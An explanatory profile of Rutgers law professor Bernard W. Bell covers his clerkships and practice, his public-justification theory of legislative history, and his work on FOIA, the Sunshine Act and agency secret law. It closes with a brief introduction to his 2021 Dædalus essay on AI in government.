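# Bernard W. Bell: his career in administrative law and his writing on AI in government

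## Who is Bernard W. Bell, and what has his career been?

Bernard W. Bell is a US legal scholar who has taught since 1994 at Rutgers Law School in Newark, New Jersey, where he is Professor of Law and Herbert Hannoch Scholar. His main field is administrative law, which governs how government agencies make rules, decide cases and enforce statutes, and how courts review them. Readers interested in AI and government are most likely to come across him through "Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?", a 2021 essay on how machine learning would affect administrative law. He published it after about a decade in legal practice and more than twenty-five years of teaching. He is not the literary scholar of the same name who wrote books on the African American novel.

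### What agencies do

Suppose a warehouse worker injures her back and applies to the Social Security Administration for disability benefits. Congress wrote the statute that promises the benefits in general terms, and the agency fills in the details by issuing general regulations, a process called rulemaking. According to the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to give public notice first and to take comments into account. The resulting regulation, called a legislative rule, has the force of law. Agencies also issue guidance, which directs staff or advises the public but lacks that force. A line official, a lower-level employee who applies policy to individual cases, then decides the worker's claim in a process called adjudication. If she later hides a job while drawing benefits, the agency can take enforcement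 action by demanding the money back and seeking a penalty.

A worker who loses her appeals inside the agency can sue in federal court, where the judge mainly checks whether the evidence supports the decision and whether the agency followed the law. Someone who challenges the regulation itself will usually rely on arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which courts set aside agency action that lacks a reasoned basis.

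The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) also recur in Bell's career. FOIA lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to exemptions. The worker could use it to ask for documents on how the agency handles back injuries, but not to get another claimant's medical file. ACUS is a federal agency that studies administrative procedure and recommends improvements. It dates from 1968 and had issued about 200 recommendations by 1995, when Congress stopped its funding, according to the ABA's *Recommendations of the Administrative Conference of the United States*. The government revived it in 2010. Disability claims are a typical subject for ACUS, and they come first among the four topics in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2013).

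### Education, clerkships and practice

Bell took his bachelor's degree at Harvard, graduating cum laude, and his law degree at Stanford. At Stanford he was notes editor of the law review, in charge of the shorter pieces written by students, and a member of the Order of the Coif, an honor society for law students near the top of their class. Neither his Rutgers Law School faculty profile, *Bernard Bell*, nor the biographies in the school's catalogs give the year of either degree.

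He then clerked for Judge Amalya L. Kearse of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and later for Justice Byron R. White of the US Supreme Court. Law clerks are usually recent graduates who spend about a year with a judge, researching cases and helping to draft opinions. The only firm date for these clerkships comes from the Supreme Court of the U.S. Library's *Law Clerks Report by Justice* (2005), which lists Bell as White's clerk for the 1982 Term (October 1982 to the following summer) and Kearse as the judge he had clerked for earlier. If he followed the usual path, he finished at Stanford in 1981 and worked for Kearse in 1981–82, but this is an inference.

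It was a good year to learn administrative law. In June 1983 White wrote the Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, still the leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review. The federal highway safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. A day earlier White had dissented in *INS v. Chadha*, where the majority struck down the legislative veto, which let one house of Congress overturn a decision Congress had delegated to the executive branch. That Term may have influenced Bell's later interests, but this is a guess, since Rutgers mentions neither case in its biographies of him.

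After the clerkships, Bell practiced at Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm. He then joined the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which represents the federal government in a district that includes Manhattan. He was first an Assistant US Attorney in the Civil Division and later senior litigation counsel. He arrived at Rutgers about eleven years after the end of the 1982 Term, but it is unclear how he divided that time between the firm and the government. The Rutgers biographies don't include dates for these jobs or mention any cases he litigated.

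The office's work is better documented. According to the *Civil Division* page of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the division's work includes defending agency regulations against legal challenge, handling Social Security and immigration cases, and representing agencies in FOIA litigation. Each assistant U.S. attorney keeps a case from the day it arrives through any appeal. The page describes the whole division, so Bell's own docket may have looked different. If it was at all typical, he spent those years on the agencies' side of disputes like the injured worker's.

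Around 2011, the Administrative Conference of the United States engaged Bell to study the Government in the Sunshine Act, the 1976 law that requires federal boards and commissions to meet in public, with exceptions. In announcing the appointment, Rutgers cited his time as a civil litigator among his qualifications. Bell said in the news release that he had long considered "both the citizenry's need for information and agency officials' need for confidentiality."

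### The Rutgers years

Bell joined Rutgers's law school in Newark in 1994. Rutgers merged it with its Camden law school in 2015, so the name of his employer differs between catalogs.

Rutgers's catalogs are the best guide to Bell's teaching. *Bernard W. Bell*, his entry in the 2004–2006 Rutgers School of Law-Newark catalog, lists six courses: torts (the law of civil injuries, such as those from negligence), legislation, administrative law, law and mass communications, privacy law, and separation of powers law (the division of authority among Congress, the president and the courts). The school's 2007–2009 catalog lists the same six, and its 2013–2015 catalog adds constitutional law and property. The Rutgers Law School catalogs for 2019–2021 and 2023–2025 list no courses for him.

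At the time of the Sunshine Act study, Bell hoped to develop a class on government transparency law that would cover open meetings and open records, including both FOIA and New Jersey's records statute. The class does not appear on any of these lists, but he may have taught it after they ended or under another title.

From June 2004 to July 2008 he was also an associate dean, first for Faculty and then for Academic Affairs and Faculty. The first title appears in the 2004–2006 catalog and the second in the 2007–2009 catalog, so his duties grew between the two. By 2013–2015 he held only the professorship and the Hannoch title, which he had held throughout.

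He has also taught as a visiting professor at two other law schools, those of Columbia and George Washington University. Rutgers does not date the visits, but its 2004–2006 catalog already lists both, so they took place in his first dozen years as a teacher. The same catalog lists his invited talks at Columbia's Legal Theory Workshop and the University of Illinois Faculty Colloquium, along with eight law journals that have published his articles. Rutgers Law School reprinted the list of journals unchanged in its 2023–2025 catalog, so a reader who relied on the official biography would miss his later work, including the AI essay.

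### Professional offices

Outside the classroom, Bell has worked mostly through two national bodies and one state commission. He belongs to the American Bar Association's Section on Administrative Law and Regulatory Practice. He sat on its Governing Council during the periods covered by the 2004–2006 and 2007–2009 catalogs and had left by 2013–2015. He was also vice chair of its Constitutional Law and Separation of Powers Committee and took part in a project on administrative procedure for interstate compacts. By about 2011, he had become vice chair of its Government Information and Right to Privacy Committee.

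The Association of American Law Schools has a section for the teachers of each subject. In the 2004–2006 catalog, Bell was chair of the Section on Defamation and Privacy Law and chair-elect of the Section on Legislation. By 2007–2009, he had chaired both and was chair-elect of the Section on Administrative Law. A chair-elect ordinarily becomes chair the following year, but Bell's later Rutgers biographies no longer mention the association, so they do not confirm that he did.

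His longest-running outside post is with the New Jersey Law Revision Commission, where he represents the dean of the law school. The commission is an independent body that looks for defects in the state's statutes and drafts corrections for the Legislature. According to its *Thirty-Ninth Annual Report* (2025), its projects come in roughly equal parts from model laws, New Jersey court decisions and suggestions by the public. They include unemployment benefits for someone whose job offer falls through, the assessment of farmland for property tax, and the time a squatter needs to gain title to land. Legislators in the 2024–2025 session introduced 23 bills based on the commission's work and enacted two. The post gives Bell, who teaches legislation, practical experience in deciding what a statute should say after a court has found it unclear.

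Rutgers already listed Bell in this role in its 2004–2006 catalog. The New Jersey Law Revision Commission's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2014) show him serving in it on September 18 of that year, when he attended on behalf of Commissioner John J. Farmer Jr.

It is unclear whether Bell still holds the commission and ABA posts. Rutgers lists both in the present tense in his profile and in its 2023–2025 catalog, but these entries were evidently reused from older text. In the profile, his Sunshine Act report is still "due in Fall 2011". In the 2023–2025 catalog, he is still conducting the study, which the 2013–2015 catalog had already put in the past tense. His professorship is not in doubt, and he was still active in the field in 2023, when he was one of five consultants to ACUS on the project behind *Disclosure of Agency Legal Materials* (2023), by Bell, Coglianese and colleagues. Another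 of the five, Michael Herz of Cardozo School of Law, had begun clerking for Justice White the year after Bell.

### "Property and privacy"

Bell's Rutgers profile begins by calling him "a constitutional law expert who specializes in property and privacy law." The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal network that hosts debates, uses the same sentence on its page for him. It adds that speakers usually supply their own biographies and that a listing does not imply that either the speaker or the Society endorses the other. The wording may therefore have come from Bell or from the law school's publicity.

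The label describes his work poorly. Privacy belongs in it, since he taught the subject under every catalog that lists his courses, chaired the law teachers' section on it and held office in the ABA committee that covers it. Constitutional law also fits, at least for the separation of powers. Property fits less well, as it appears only in the 2013–2015 course list and he held no professional office in the field. The label also omits administrative law and legislation. He taught both throughout, and much of his scholarship is about statutes and agencies.

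The Federalist Society's page on Bell lists two events. One was a discussion of the federal judiciary with the student chapter at Rutgers. The other, for the society's administrative law group, previewed *PDR Network v. Carlton & Harris Chiropractic*, a Supreme Court case about whether a trial court had to accept a federal agency's reading of the statute that restricts junk faxes.

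## What has he argued about statutes, agencies and courts?

Bell's most developed idea is that a government owes the public an explanation of its commands and that courts should hold the government to that explanation. He worked this out around 1999 and 2000 in articles on how judges read statutes. His later, shorter pieces deal more with the agencies that carry out statutes.

### Legislative history without intent

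When a statute's words leave a case unclear, American judges have often turned to its legislative history, meaning the committee reports, floor debates and other records that Congress produces before a vote. The usual justification is that these records reveal what Congress intended. By the 1990s, a group of judges and scholars led by Justice Antonin Scalia, known as the new textualists, had attacked this practice. They argued that a majority of legislators rarely shares a single intention, and that only the text becomes law. Both sides assumed that legislative history is useful only as evidence of intent. In *Legislative History Without Legislative Intent*, Bell (1999) rejected that assumption. He accepted most of the textualists' case against intent but still found a use for some of the history.

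Bell thinks a legislature's official explanation of a statute should have legal effect of its own. He starts from an analogy with promises. Someone who promises to repay a loan owes the money even if he never meant to pay, because the promise itself creates the obligation.

Bell argues that legislatures owe citizens explanations, mainly because citizens are sovereign and legislators are their agents. Parents can ask a babysitter why the child stayed up late, but a soldier cannot demand reasons from an officer, whose authority does not come from the soldier. Bell adds that people affected by a decision deserve reasons simply as persons. He thinks this is the better argument for requiring reasons from courts and agencies, since voters control them only indirectly.

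Bell also argues that a government must not mislead the people it governs. Suppose a legislature bars optometrists from giving eye examinations and calls this a health measure, while most members really want to protect ophthalmologists from competition. A court that read the statute in light of the secret purpose would further the deception. Bell would have courts hold legislators to their public explanation, whereas Judge Frank Easterbrook had argued that courts should stick to the text because it better captures the bargain legislators struck.

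This duty goes further than the right to information under FOIA, the subject of much of his other writing. FOIA covers only existing records, whereas Bell wants the legislature to produce an explanation. He does not want courts to strike down statutes that lack one, though other scholars had proposed something close to that. Gerald Gunther wanted courts to judge the distinctions that statutes draw between people only by the officially stated reasons for them, and Susan Rose-Ackerman wanted courts to invalidate provisions that contradict a statute's declared purpose.

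Bell feared that judges would second-guess the quality of legislators' reasons, as they had with agencies. Congress had asked agencies only for "a concise general statement" of each regulation's basis and purpose, and courts had developed rigorous review from that phrase. *State Farm*, the airbag case from his year with Justice White, is the best-known example of such review. He would therefore use the duty only as a guide to interpretation. Lawyers call such a principle an underenforced constitutional norm because it binds the government even though courts do not fully enforce it.

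Bell then argues that if the legislature must explain its statutes, each member has a duty to learn the explanation and to object if she disagrees. A member who votes yes without objecting gives what he calls constructive assent, meaning that the law treats her as having agreed, whatever she privately thought. Her vote adopts both the text and its "public justification".

Documents qualify only if all members had access to them and a chance to respond before the vote, and if the members themselves treat them as authoritative. For Congress, this leaves committee reports, statements by the floor manager who steers the bill through debate, and a sponsor's statement on an amendment that no committee has considered. Hearing transcripts, speeches to the press and affidavits sworn afterward do not count. If several members dispute a passage during debate, courts should stop relying on it, though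 one dissenter is not enough. The statute's text always carries more weight than these documents.

### The jeep and the motorboats

Bell illustrates the method with a version of a puzzle that the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller made famous. A city ordinance provides that "no motor vehicles are allowed in Founders' Park." One lawsuit seeks permission to use motorboats there, and another seeks the removal of a war monument made from a World War II jeep.

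The council acted after cars and motorcycles hit pedestrians on the park's roads. The committee report and the committee's chair presented the ordinance as a solution to those accidents. During the debate, two supporters said that the jeep would have to go. Two others welcomed a cut in pollution, including from motorboats. The ordinance passed by 18 votes to 13. The majority leader later swore that ten members had worried about the boats but kept quiet because they expected the council to reject an exemption.

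A new textualist looks up "motor vehicle", finds that it means a self-propelled vehicle with wheels, and so removes the jeep and allows the boats. An intentionalist weighs all the evidence of what the council wanted and probably does the reverse. Bell's judge reads only the ordinance, the committee report and the chair's remarks, and concludes that the policy is to keep moving vehicles off the park's roads. The jeep does not move and the boats do not use the roads, so both can stay.

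The example suits his method because the report and the chair give the same narrow purpose. The jeep is still the harder of the two cases. It is a motor vehicle by the dictionary definition, so here the explanation narrows words that look fairly clear, even though Bell gives the text priority.

### What do legislators vote on?

Textualists object to relying on committee reports on constitutional grounds. A bill becomes law only if both houses pass it and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. A committee report does not go through that process, and members cannot amend it on the floor, so textualists see little reason to count it as law.

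Bell replies that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what a vote on a bill means. Either house can reject a bill, and the president can refuse to sign it, because of what the report says about it. Members often know the report better than the bill. Bell also points out that few legislators read the bills they vote on, and those who do may understand the words differently, so textualists must presume that members voted on the ordinary meaning of the text because they had a duty to know it. He asks for the same presumption about the official explanation.

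The comparison is a good argument against the view that textualism describes what legislators really do. It is less convincing about whether legislators have a chance to object. Bell concedes in a footnote that special rules in the House often leave an individual member no realistic opportunity to comment, but answers that such rules can also prevent amendments to the text. He also admits that the argument is partly circular, since legislators may have begun to treat committee reports as authoritative because courts did.

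Bell also sees reason for Congress to explain its purposes in committee reports rather than in the statute itself. He argues that preambles tend to be vague and that a binding statement of purpose could force bad results in cases nobody foresaw, whereas a committee report can guide judges without binding them.

Public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, posed a deeper challenge. If legislators rank three proposals in certain conflicting ways, the winner depends on the order of the votes, so the statute may have no purpose to explain. Bell responds that the theory treats legislators' preferences as fixed before any debate, and that the endless cycling between proposals it predicts is rare in Congress.

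He also tested his approach on real cases. In 1982, Congress amended the Voting Rights Act so that minority voters could win a case without proving intentional discrimination, by showing that they had less opportunity to "elect representatives of their choice". In *Chisom v. Roemer* (1991), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that "representatives" included elected judges. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have excluded judicial elections without anyone mentioning it, and compared its silence to the dog that did not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. Scalia dissented, arguing that Congress can change the law without announcing it.

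Bell agreed with Stevens that the silence mattered but thought his reason was wrong, because the Court had no evidence of what members of Congress would have found worth mentioning. He argued that judges should instead ask whether excluding judicial elections would serve the act's stated purposes and fit the other voting laws. If a reading of ambiguous words is doubtful on those grounds and the official explanation never mentions it, judges may reject that reading. On this view, silence counts against a major change in the law because Congress had a duty to explain the change.

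### Should courts discipline Congress?

New textualists also had a practical argument. If judges ignored legislative history, they said, Congress would have to draft more precisely, and its staff and lobbyists could no longer slip their views into the record. Bell (2000), in *R-E-S-P-E-C-T*, asked whether correcting Congress is the courts' job at all. He opened with a spoof advertisement for a "guru/babysitter" to take charge of an unruly organization, with preference for judges and law professors. (His author's note also confirms that he graduated from Stanford in 1981.)

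Bell argues that the new textualists are inconsistent. They generally defer to Congress, both when someone challenges a statute as unconstitutional and when someone claims that Congress broke its own procedures in passing it. Yet when they interpret statutes, they overrule Congress's judgment about how to legislate. Bell considers whether this exception could be justified by the original intent of the Constitution's framers, the idea that courts should keep the political process fair, or underenforced constitutional norms, and finds that none of these theories justifies it.

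The last of these may conflict with Bell's own work, because he had relied on underenforced norms a year earlier and also wants judges to encourage good legislative habits. A possible difference is that Congress already publishes explanations and knows that courts use them, so his method supports a practice that Congress chose, while the textualists' method penalizes it. Bell also presented the approach in a talk at Columbia's Legal Theory Workshop, *The Public Justification Approach to Statutory Interpretation* (2000).

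How judges interpret statutes also affects how much power agencies have. In his 1999 article on legislative history, Bell shared the worry that judges who refuse to look beyond the text will find more statutes ambiguous. Under the *Chevron* doctrine then in force, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so more ambiguity meant more policymaking by agencies. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Judges now settle such questions themselves, so the materials they consult matter even more.

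In *Dead Again*, Bell (1999) took up the related problem of how much Congress may leave to others. The article's subtitle names the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand over its legislative power without guidance, and the "rules/standards dilemma". A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it. The subtitle also includes the line item veto. In 1996 Congress gave the president this power to cancel individual parts of a law, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. Bell returned to rules and standards in *R-E-S-P-E-C-T*, where he argued that federal courts had already proved unable to police vague statutes.

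### Race and the "anemic" state

In 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Bell's Rutgers colleague Kathryn Kovacs wrote in *Introduction to Symposium on Racism in Administrative Law* that she had long treated racism as someone else's topic. About thirty scholars signed up for her symposium on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. Bell contributed *Race and Administrative Law*, in which he asked why the field's leading scholarship and court decisions seem so color-blind. He wrote in a footnote, "My own administrative law articles have been no less color-blind," but added that his blog posts had dealt with some issues of race and gender.

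He begins with critics who see agencies as a threat to liberty. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had linked this view to excessive criminal punishment. It wanted fewer regulatory crimes, a defense for people who did not know the law, and a return to reading unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Bell accepts that the country imprisons too many people but calls Cato's argument "a cynical use" of the problem. He writes that prisons are not full of executives who broke banking or environmental regulations, and that bankers do not routinely face "stop and frisk" searches.

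He also portrays the state as anemic, failing to protect vulnerable people from private power. His main example is railroad crossings. Under laws of 1970 and 1973, the federal government set safety standards and paid states to fix dangerous crossings in order of priority. Bell thinks the program could have nearly eliminated crossing accidents, but a 2004 *New York Times* investigation found serious failures. Federal officials had reportedly told railroads to stop reporting every accident promptly because there were too many reports to handle. Some federally funded gates and warning lights came on late. It took safety investigators about 25 years to get a regulation requiring black boxes on trains, and the regulation did not require the boxes to survive a crash.

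Bell suspects that governments have been slower to build bridges and underpasses at crossings in poor and Black neighborhoods. He gives no figures and says he would like to see the data. The example therefore supports his claim about weak regulation much better than it does a claim about race.

He then makes four observations about the field:

- **Process and substance.** Critical race theorists, who study how law sustains racial inequality, look more at what policies do than at how agencies make them. Bell thinks this is where the stronger criticism lies, although procedure has biases too. A regulated company can almost always challenge an agency in court, for example, while the people a regulation should protect often struggle to get a hearing. He also values the focus on process because it lets scholars with opposed politics work together.
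- **Procedure as a check.** Departures from normal procedure can expose discrimination. The Trump administration failed to end protection for immigrants brought to the country as children because it had not explained the decision adequately. Its attempt to add a citizenship question to the census failed partly because officials had been dishonest about their reasons.
- **The federal focus.** Scholars mostly study the national government, but local governments run the police, schools and zoning that affect people of color every day.
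- **Decisions that cannot wait.** Administrative law works best when someone can review a decision before it takes effect. Police officers and some other line officials have to act first. The law can even get in the way afterward, since the procedural rights of government employees make it harder to discipline or dismiss an abusive officer.

The second observation resembles his work on statutes, which also depends on the government's duty to give honest reasons. Bell acknowledges that he has explained the field's color-blindness more than he has offered a remedy for it.

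### Who can fire an agency head

Bell also reports in the post the complaint that agencies are too free of elected officials, though he remarks that for some critics only the president seems to count. The Supreme Court was moving toward greater presidential control. Congress has protected the heads of some agencies by letting the president remove them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in this way. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it reached the same result for the director of the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

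Bell has written two essays on the subject for *The Regulatory Review*, an online publication about regulation. "The Appointment and Removal Litigation Ecosystem" is about how *Collins* clarified the scope of for-cause removal. "Revisiting the Constitutionality of Independent Agencies" is broader. According to the publication's summary, the Court "has destabilized principles" on how Congress may structure agencies and protect their heads from removal.

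## What has he done on public access to government information?

Bell wants agencies to show the public more of what they do, but he also takes into account the expense to agencies and the loss of candor. He has worked on the subject as a consultant to ACUS and written about it on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, where many of his posts are about FOIA cases. Rutgers linked this interest to his 1999 article on legislative history, which it called "premised on the public's right to know."

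### The Sunshine Act study

The Sunshine Act requires agencies with several heads, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, to hold open meetings. The requirement applies whenever enough members to make a decision meet and discuss agency business, and the agency must announce the meeting at least seven days ahead.

Many commissioners dislike airing tentative views in public. Earlier studies had found that they traded written messages, used staff as go-betweens, talked in groups too small to count as a meeting, or decided matters by written ballot without meeting (notational voting). The act permits all of this. Bull noted in *Government in the Sunshine Act* (2014) that three-member commissions have a particular difficulty, because any two members may be enough to make a conversation a meeting.

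ACUS (2011) asked whether the act inhibits deliberation and whether Congress could improve it without giving up openness. In 1995, an ACUS committee had proposed a trial of five to seven years in which commissioners could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. In return, they would stop using written ballots for important matters and hold regular public meetings. ACUS closed before its full membership could vote on the proposal.

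Bell planned to survey agencies about their written votes, their closed sessions and the background documents they gave to spectators. He also planned to interview commissioners, journalists' organizations and public interest groups, and to look at how the states run open meetings. Congress had barely changed the Government in the Sunshine Act since 1976, and he thought the project was a good opportunity to consider whether the act should address email.

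His report was due in fall 2011, but there is no sign that he delivered one. ACUS's 2014 recommendation was based on Reeve Bull's *Final Report on the Sunshine Act*, which ACUS dates to May 7, 2014. Bull had been the official in charge of the ACUS committee meeting on the project in September 2011. Bell did at least part of the research, since Bull credits him with the finding that 14 of 32 agencies settled more than 75% of their matters by written ballot. It is unclear why Bull took over, or whether Bell gave him a draft or only the survey results.

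The figure shows how much business agencies conduct outside the act, but not how much debate the public missed, since many of those matters may have been routine. ACUS decided against curbing written ballots. Officials had complained about the act but said they could work under it, and ACUS thought banning the ballots would disrupt their agencies. ACUS instead asked agencies to post agendas and documents before meetings, and to publish a short summary of whatever they decided in closed session or in writing.

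### Secret law

ACUS usually addresses its recommendations to agencies, but in 2022 it sought advice on changes that only Congress could make to get more of agencies' legal materials online. It hired five law professors: Bell, Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania, Michael Herz of Cardozo, Margaret Kwoka of Ohio State University and Orly Lobel of the University of San Diego. Kwoka was the lead consultant, according to the project summary. The group met more than 20 times over 11 months, consulted representatives of 50 federal agencies and received more than 30 written comments. They wrote their 157-page report, *Disclosure of Agency Legal Materials*, jointly, so it is hard to say which of its ideas came from Bell.

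*Enhancing Public Access to Agency Law*, by Bell, Coglianese and three colleagues, criticizes secret law, meaning standards that an agency applies to people without making them public. It cites Lon Fuller's view that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a legal rule that the government keeps secret. Agency law can be secret in practice even when officials would release it to anyone who asked, because people do not ask for documents they have never heard of. The worker with the injured back could request the agency's instructions on back injuries only if she guessed that they existed. Bell and his colleagues therefore proposed that agencies post on their websites all the legal material they would have to release on request, a practice lawyers call affirmative disclosure.

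During the consultation, the watchdog group CREW objected that the phrase "agency legal materials" had no generally accepted definition. The consultants' report defines it broadly as documents that create, interpret, apply or explain legal rights and duties, or that deal with their enforcement, along with the legal limits on the agency itself. Examples include regulations, rulings on benefits claims, and letters telling a company that the agency will not enforce a requirement against it.

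The consultants left FOIA's exemptions unchanged. This made the proposals easier for agencies to accept, since agencies would publish only what a requester could already get. It also limits the proposals, because an agency that can refuse a request for its standards under an exemption can also keep them off its website. One exemption protects guidelines for law enforcement investigations when publication might help people evade the law. Bell has written about that exemption in a separate post on *Knight First Amendment Institute v. USCIS*, a Second Circuit case.

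### What ACUS adopted

The report made seventeen proposals for legislation. ACUS adopted its own eight-paragraph version on June 15, 2023. The table compares the main terms.

| Subject | The five consultants | ACUS |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings in individual cases | Post final opinions and orders | Post them if the law required the agency to offer an evidentiary hearing, whether or not the agency treats them as precedent |
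| Enforcement | Post decisions such as fines, penalties, inspection records and waivers | Post written decisions not to enforce a requirement, such as waivers |
| Settlements | Post those that resolve actual or pending litigation | Post all those to which the agency is a party |
| Opinions of the agency's chief lawyers | Post those that function as law | Post those that are legally binding |
| Opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Post formal opinions | No proposal |
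| Agreements between agencies | Post them | Post those that affect a member of the public |
| Lawsuits to make an agency post material | Allow them | Allow them |

In *Affirmatively Disclosing Agency Legal Materials* (The Regulatory Review, 2023), the consultants wrote that the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) had largely followed their recommendations and had kept five of their six categories of documents. This is a generous description of how ACUS treated enforcement documents. The text it adopted covers decisions not to take enforcement action, which the public is least likely to hear about, but has no separate entry for fines or inspection records. Agencies would have to post those only if they fell under another heading, such as final orders.

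The missing category is the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits. The consultants thought they were asking for little, because the Justice Department's written policy was already similar. CREW had urged ACUS to call for the release of all available opinions. Bell had written a three-part series in 2019 on whether the office has a duty to publish its opinions.

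ACUS also rewrote the consultants' proposal for limiting costs. Some agencies issue huge numbers of nearly identical decisions, and posting them all would take staff and money for little benefit. The five consultants would have let an agency exempt such documents by regulation, but only if posting them was impracticable and the documents were so repetitive that the public would gain almost nothing. The agency would first have had to invite public comment, and then to publish samples or overall figures instead. ACUS would allow an exemption if the documents vary little or if posting them would be misleading. The consultants regretted that ACUS also removed the express requirement for public comment. Allowing agencies to withhold documents as misleading is the more worrying change, because an agency could make that claim about almost any decision it found awkward.

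The provision on lawsuits matters because federal appeals courts disagree. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases against agencies, held in 2017 that a judge can order an agency to give a document to the person who sued for it but cannot make the agency publish it. The Ninth Circuit in 2019 and the Second Circuit in 2021 held that judges can order publication. If judges cannot, an agency that neglects its website risks only having to hand over documents one request at a time. For people who did not want to sue, the consultants proposed letting them request any document an agency should have posted and receive it quickly and without a fee. ACUS endorsed such requests but left out the speed and the fee waiver.

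Other proposals concerned the president. Federal law already requires publication of executive orders and proclamations, but presidents also issue memoranda that have the same effect. The consultants wanted the duty to publish to depend on what a directive does, not on its label. ACUS did not take this up, but it agreed that agencies should write disclosure plans and added a duty to publish who holds delegated authority and who takes over when an office is vacant.

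Bell and his colleagues published two articles from the project in 2024, a shorter one based on their executive summary and a revised version of the whole report in the *Michigan Journal of Environmental & Administrative Law*. ACUS sent Congress a legislative package in December 2023, after convening a working group that included some of the five. Congress does not appear to have enacted it; when Bell returned to the subject in 2026, he cited the ACUS recommendation but no new statute.

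### A sham request and a dead orca

Bell often blogs about cases in which a rule that protects officials for good reasons has a troubling result. One of these, *Campaign Legal Center v. DOJ* (2022), grew out of the census citizenship question. The Justice Department had asked for the question in 2017, supposedly to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the Commerce Department, which runs the census, had asked it to make the request.

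The Campaign Legal Center, a voting rights group, used FOIA to seek the Justice Department's internal records on the request. The department invoked the deliberative process privilege, which protects the advice officials give before a decision so that they can speak frankly. In *FOIA News*, Mulvey reproduces the opening of Bell's series on the case. Bell asks whether an agency can use the privilege to shield its discussions of "a sham memo" when it knows that another agency will use the memo to hide its own real reasons. The D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency can.

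Bell used the case to examine a "rarely referenced" government-misconduct exception to the privilege. The argument for applying it is strong, since the privilege protects candid advice in order to improve decisions, and here secrecy protected a false explanation to the public. But a broad exception would be hard to limit. Requesters could allege bad faith whenever they wanted an agency's drafts, and officials who expected this would put less in writing.

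*Marino v. NOAA* (2022) is closer to the problem of secret law. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had issued permits that required SeaWorld to perform autopsies on its orcas, and later decided that it had no authority to enforce those terms. Scientists and animal welfare groups who wanted the results sued, but the D.C. Circuit held that they lacked standing, which requires an injury that a court ruling is likely to remedy.

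Bell gave his post the subtitle "Standing, Agency Inaction, and Secret Unreviewable Law". An agency that decides it lacks a power has interpreted the law, and the decision can matter as much as a regulation. But the agency may never announce the decision, and people who find out may be unable to challenge it. The ACUS proposals would require agencies to post binding legal opinions and many decisions not to enforce the law, but publication would not give anyone standing to sue.

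### Should the government pay journalists to clean up its data?

Bell's concern with cost is clearest in *FOIA and Data-Driven Journalism*, a June 2026 post on Notice & Comment. The post responds to Frank LaMonte, a CNN lawyer who used to head a freedom of information center at the University of Florida. LaMonte notes that government records are often incomplete or badly organized, and that reporters spend a great deal of time making them usable. The FBI has acknowledged that two newspapers had better data on police shootings than it did. LaMonte calls the reporters' effort "shadow work", a job the government has pushed onto others, much as shops leave customers to bag their own groceries. Bell's own example of data-driven journalism is the *New York Times* investigation of railroad crossings, which he had already used in his post on race.

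LaMonte wants agencies to pay news organizations for the hours they spend cleaning up government records, at the hourly rate the agencies charge for producing them. His model is net metering, under which a utility credits homeowners for the power their solar panels feed into the grid. The organizations would have to post the records online for free. LaMonte would limit the program to the news media, and perhaps to nonprofit outlets.

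Bell calls LaMonte's proposal "intriguing" and accepts that the work benefits the public, but he objects that agencies would have no say in what they paid for. Some data are not worth the cost of collecting or cleaning, and an agency may have left them alone because it needed the money for its main job. FOIA does not require agencies to create documents, but the plan would make them pay others to do so. Bell does not think letting officials choose which projects to fund would solve the problem, because news organizations could not count on the income and officials might favor friendly coverage. He thinks such a system would almost certainly violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

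He also fears that the payments would come out of agencies' FOIA budgets, which are already too small. Delays in answering requests hurt people who need records for their own cases. Immigrants facing deportation, for example, often wait a long time for their government files and can hardly assess their claims without them. Bell would prefer that agencies get more money to organize their records and publish more of them. He adds that LaMonte does not seem to consider that paying news organizations might lead them to file many more requests.

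Finally, Bell objects that the limits on who gets paid are arbitrary. University researchers and advocacy groups do similar work, and for-profit newspapers produced much of the journalism that LaMonte praises. LaMonte worries that the public would not want to subsidize polarizing advocacy. Bell answers that in more than fifteen years of reviewing cases, he has not found most nonprofit groups' requests especially polarizing. He predicts that the limits would not last and that the government would either expand the program or abolish it. Expanding it would be fairer but would take more money from the FOIA offices he wants to protect.

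## How did he come to write about AI in government, and what did he argue?

Bell's essay on AI appeared in the summer 2021 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue was about the "administrative state", a common name for federal agencies and their powers. Stephen Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, had promised in 2017 to deconstruct it, and the guest editor, Mark Tushnet of Harvard, wanted to explore what deconstruction or reconstruction might mean. In his *Introduction*, Tushnet (2021) described three options: Congress could write detailed regulations itself, lawyers could make small repairs to existing doctrine, or the government could try more flexible ways of regulating. He wrote that the essays by Bell and Cary Coglianese hinted at the third option, though he admitted in a note that he had no expertise in AI. Bell's essay doesn't fit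 that option well, because he spends much of it explaining why existing law would block the most ambitious uses of AI.

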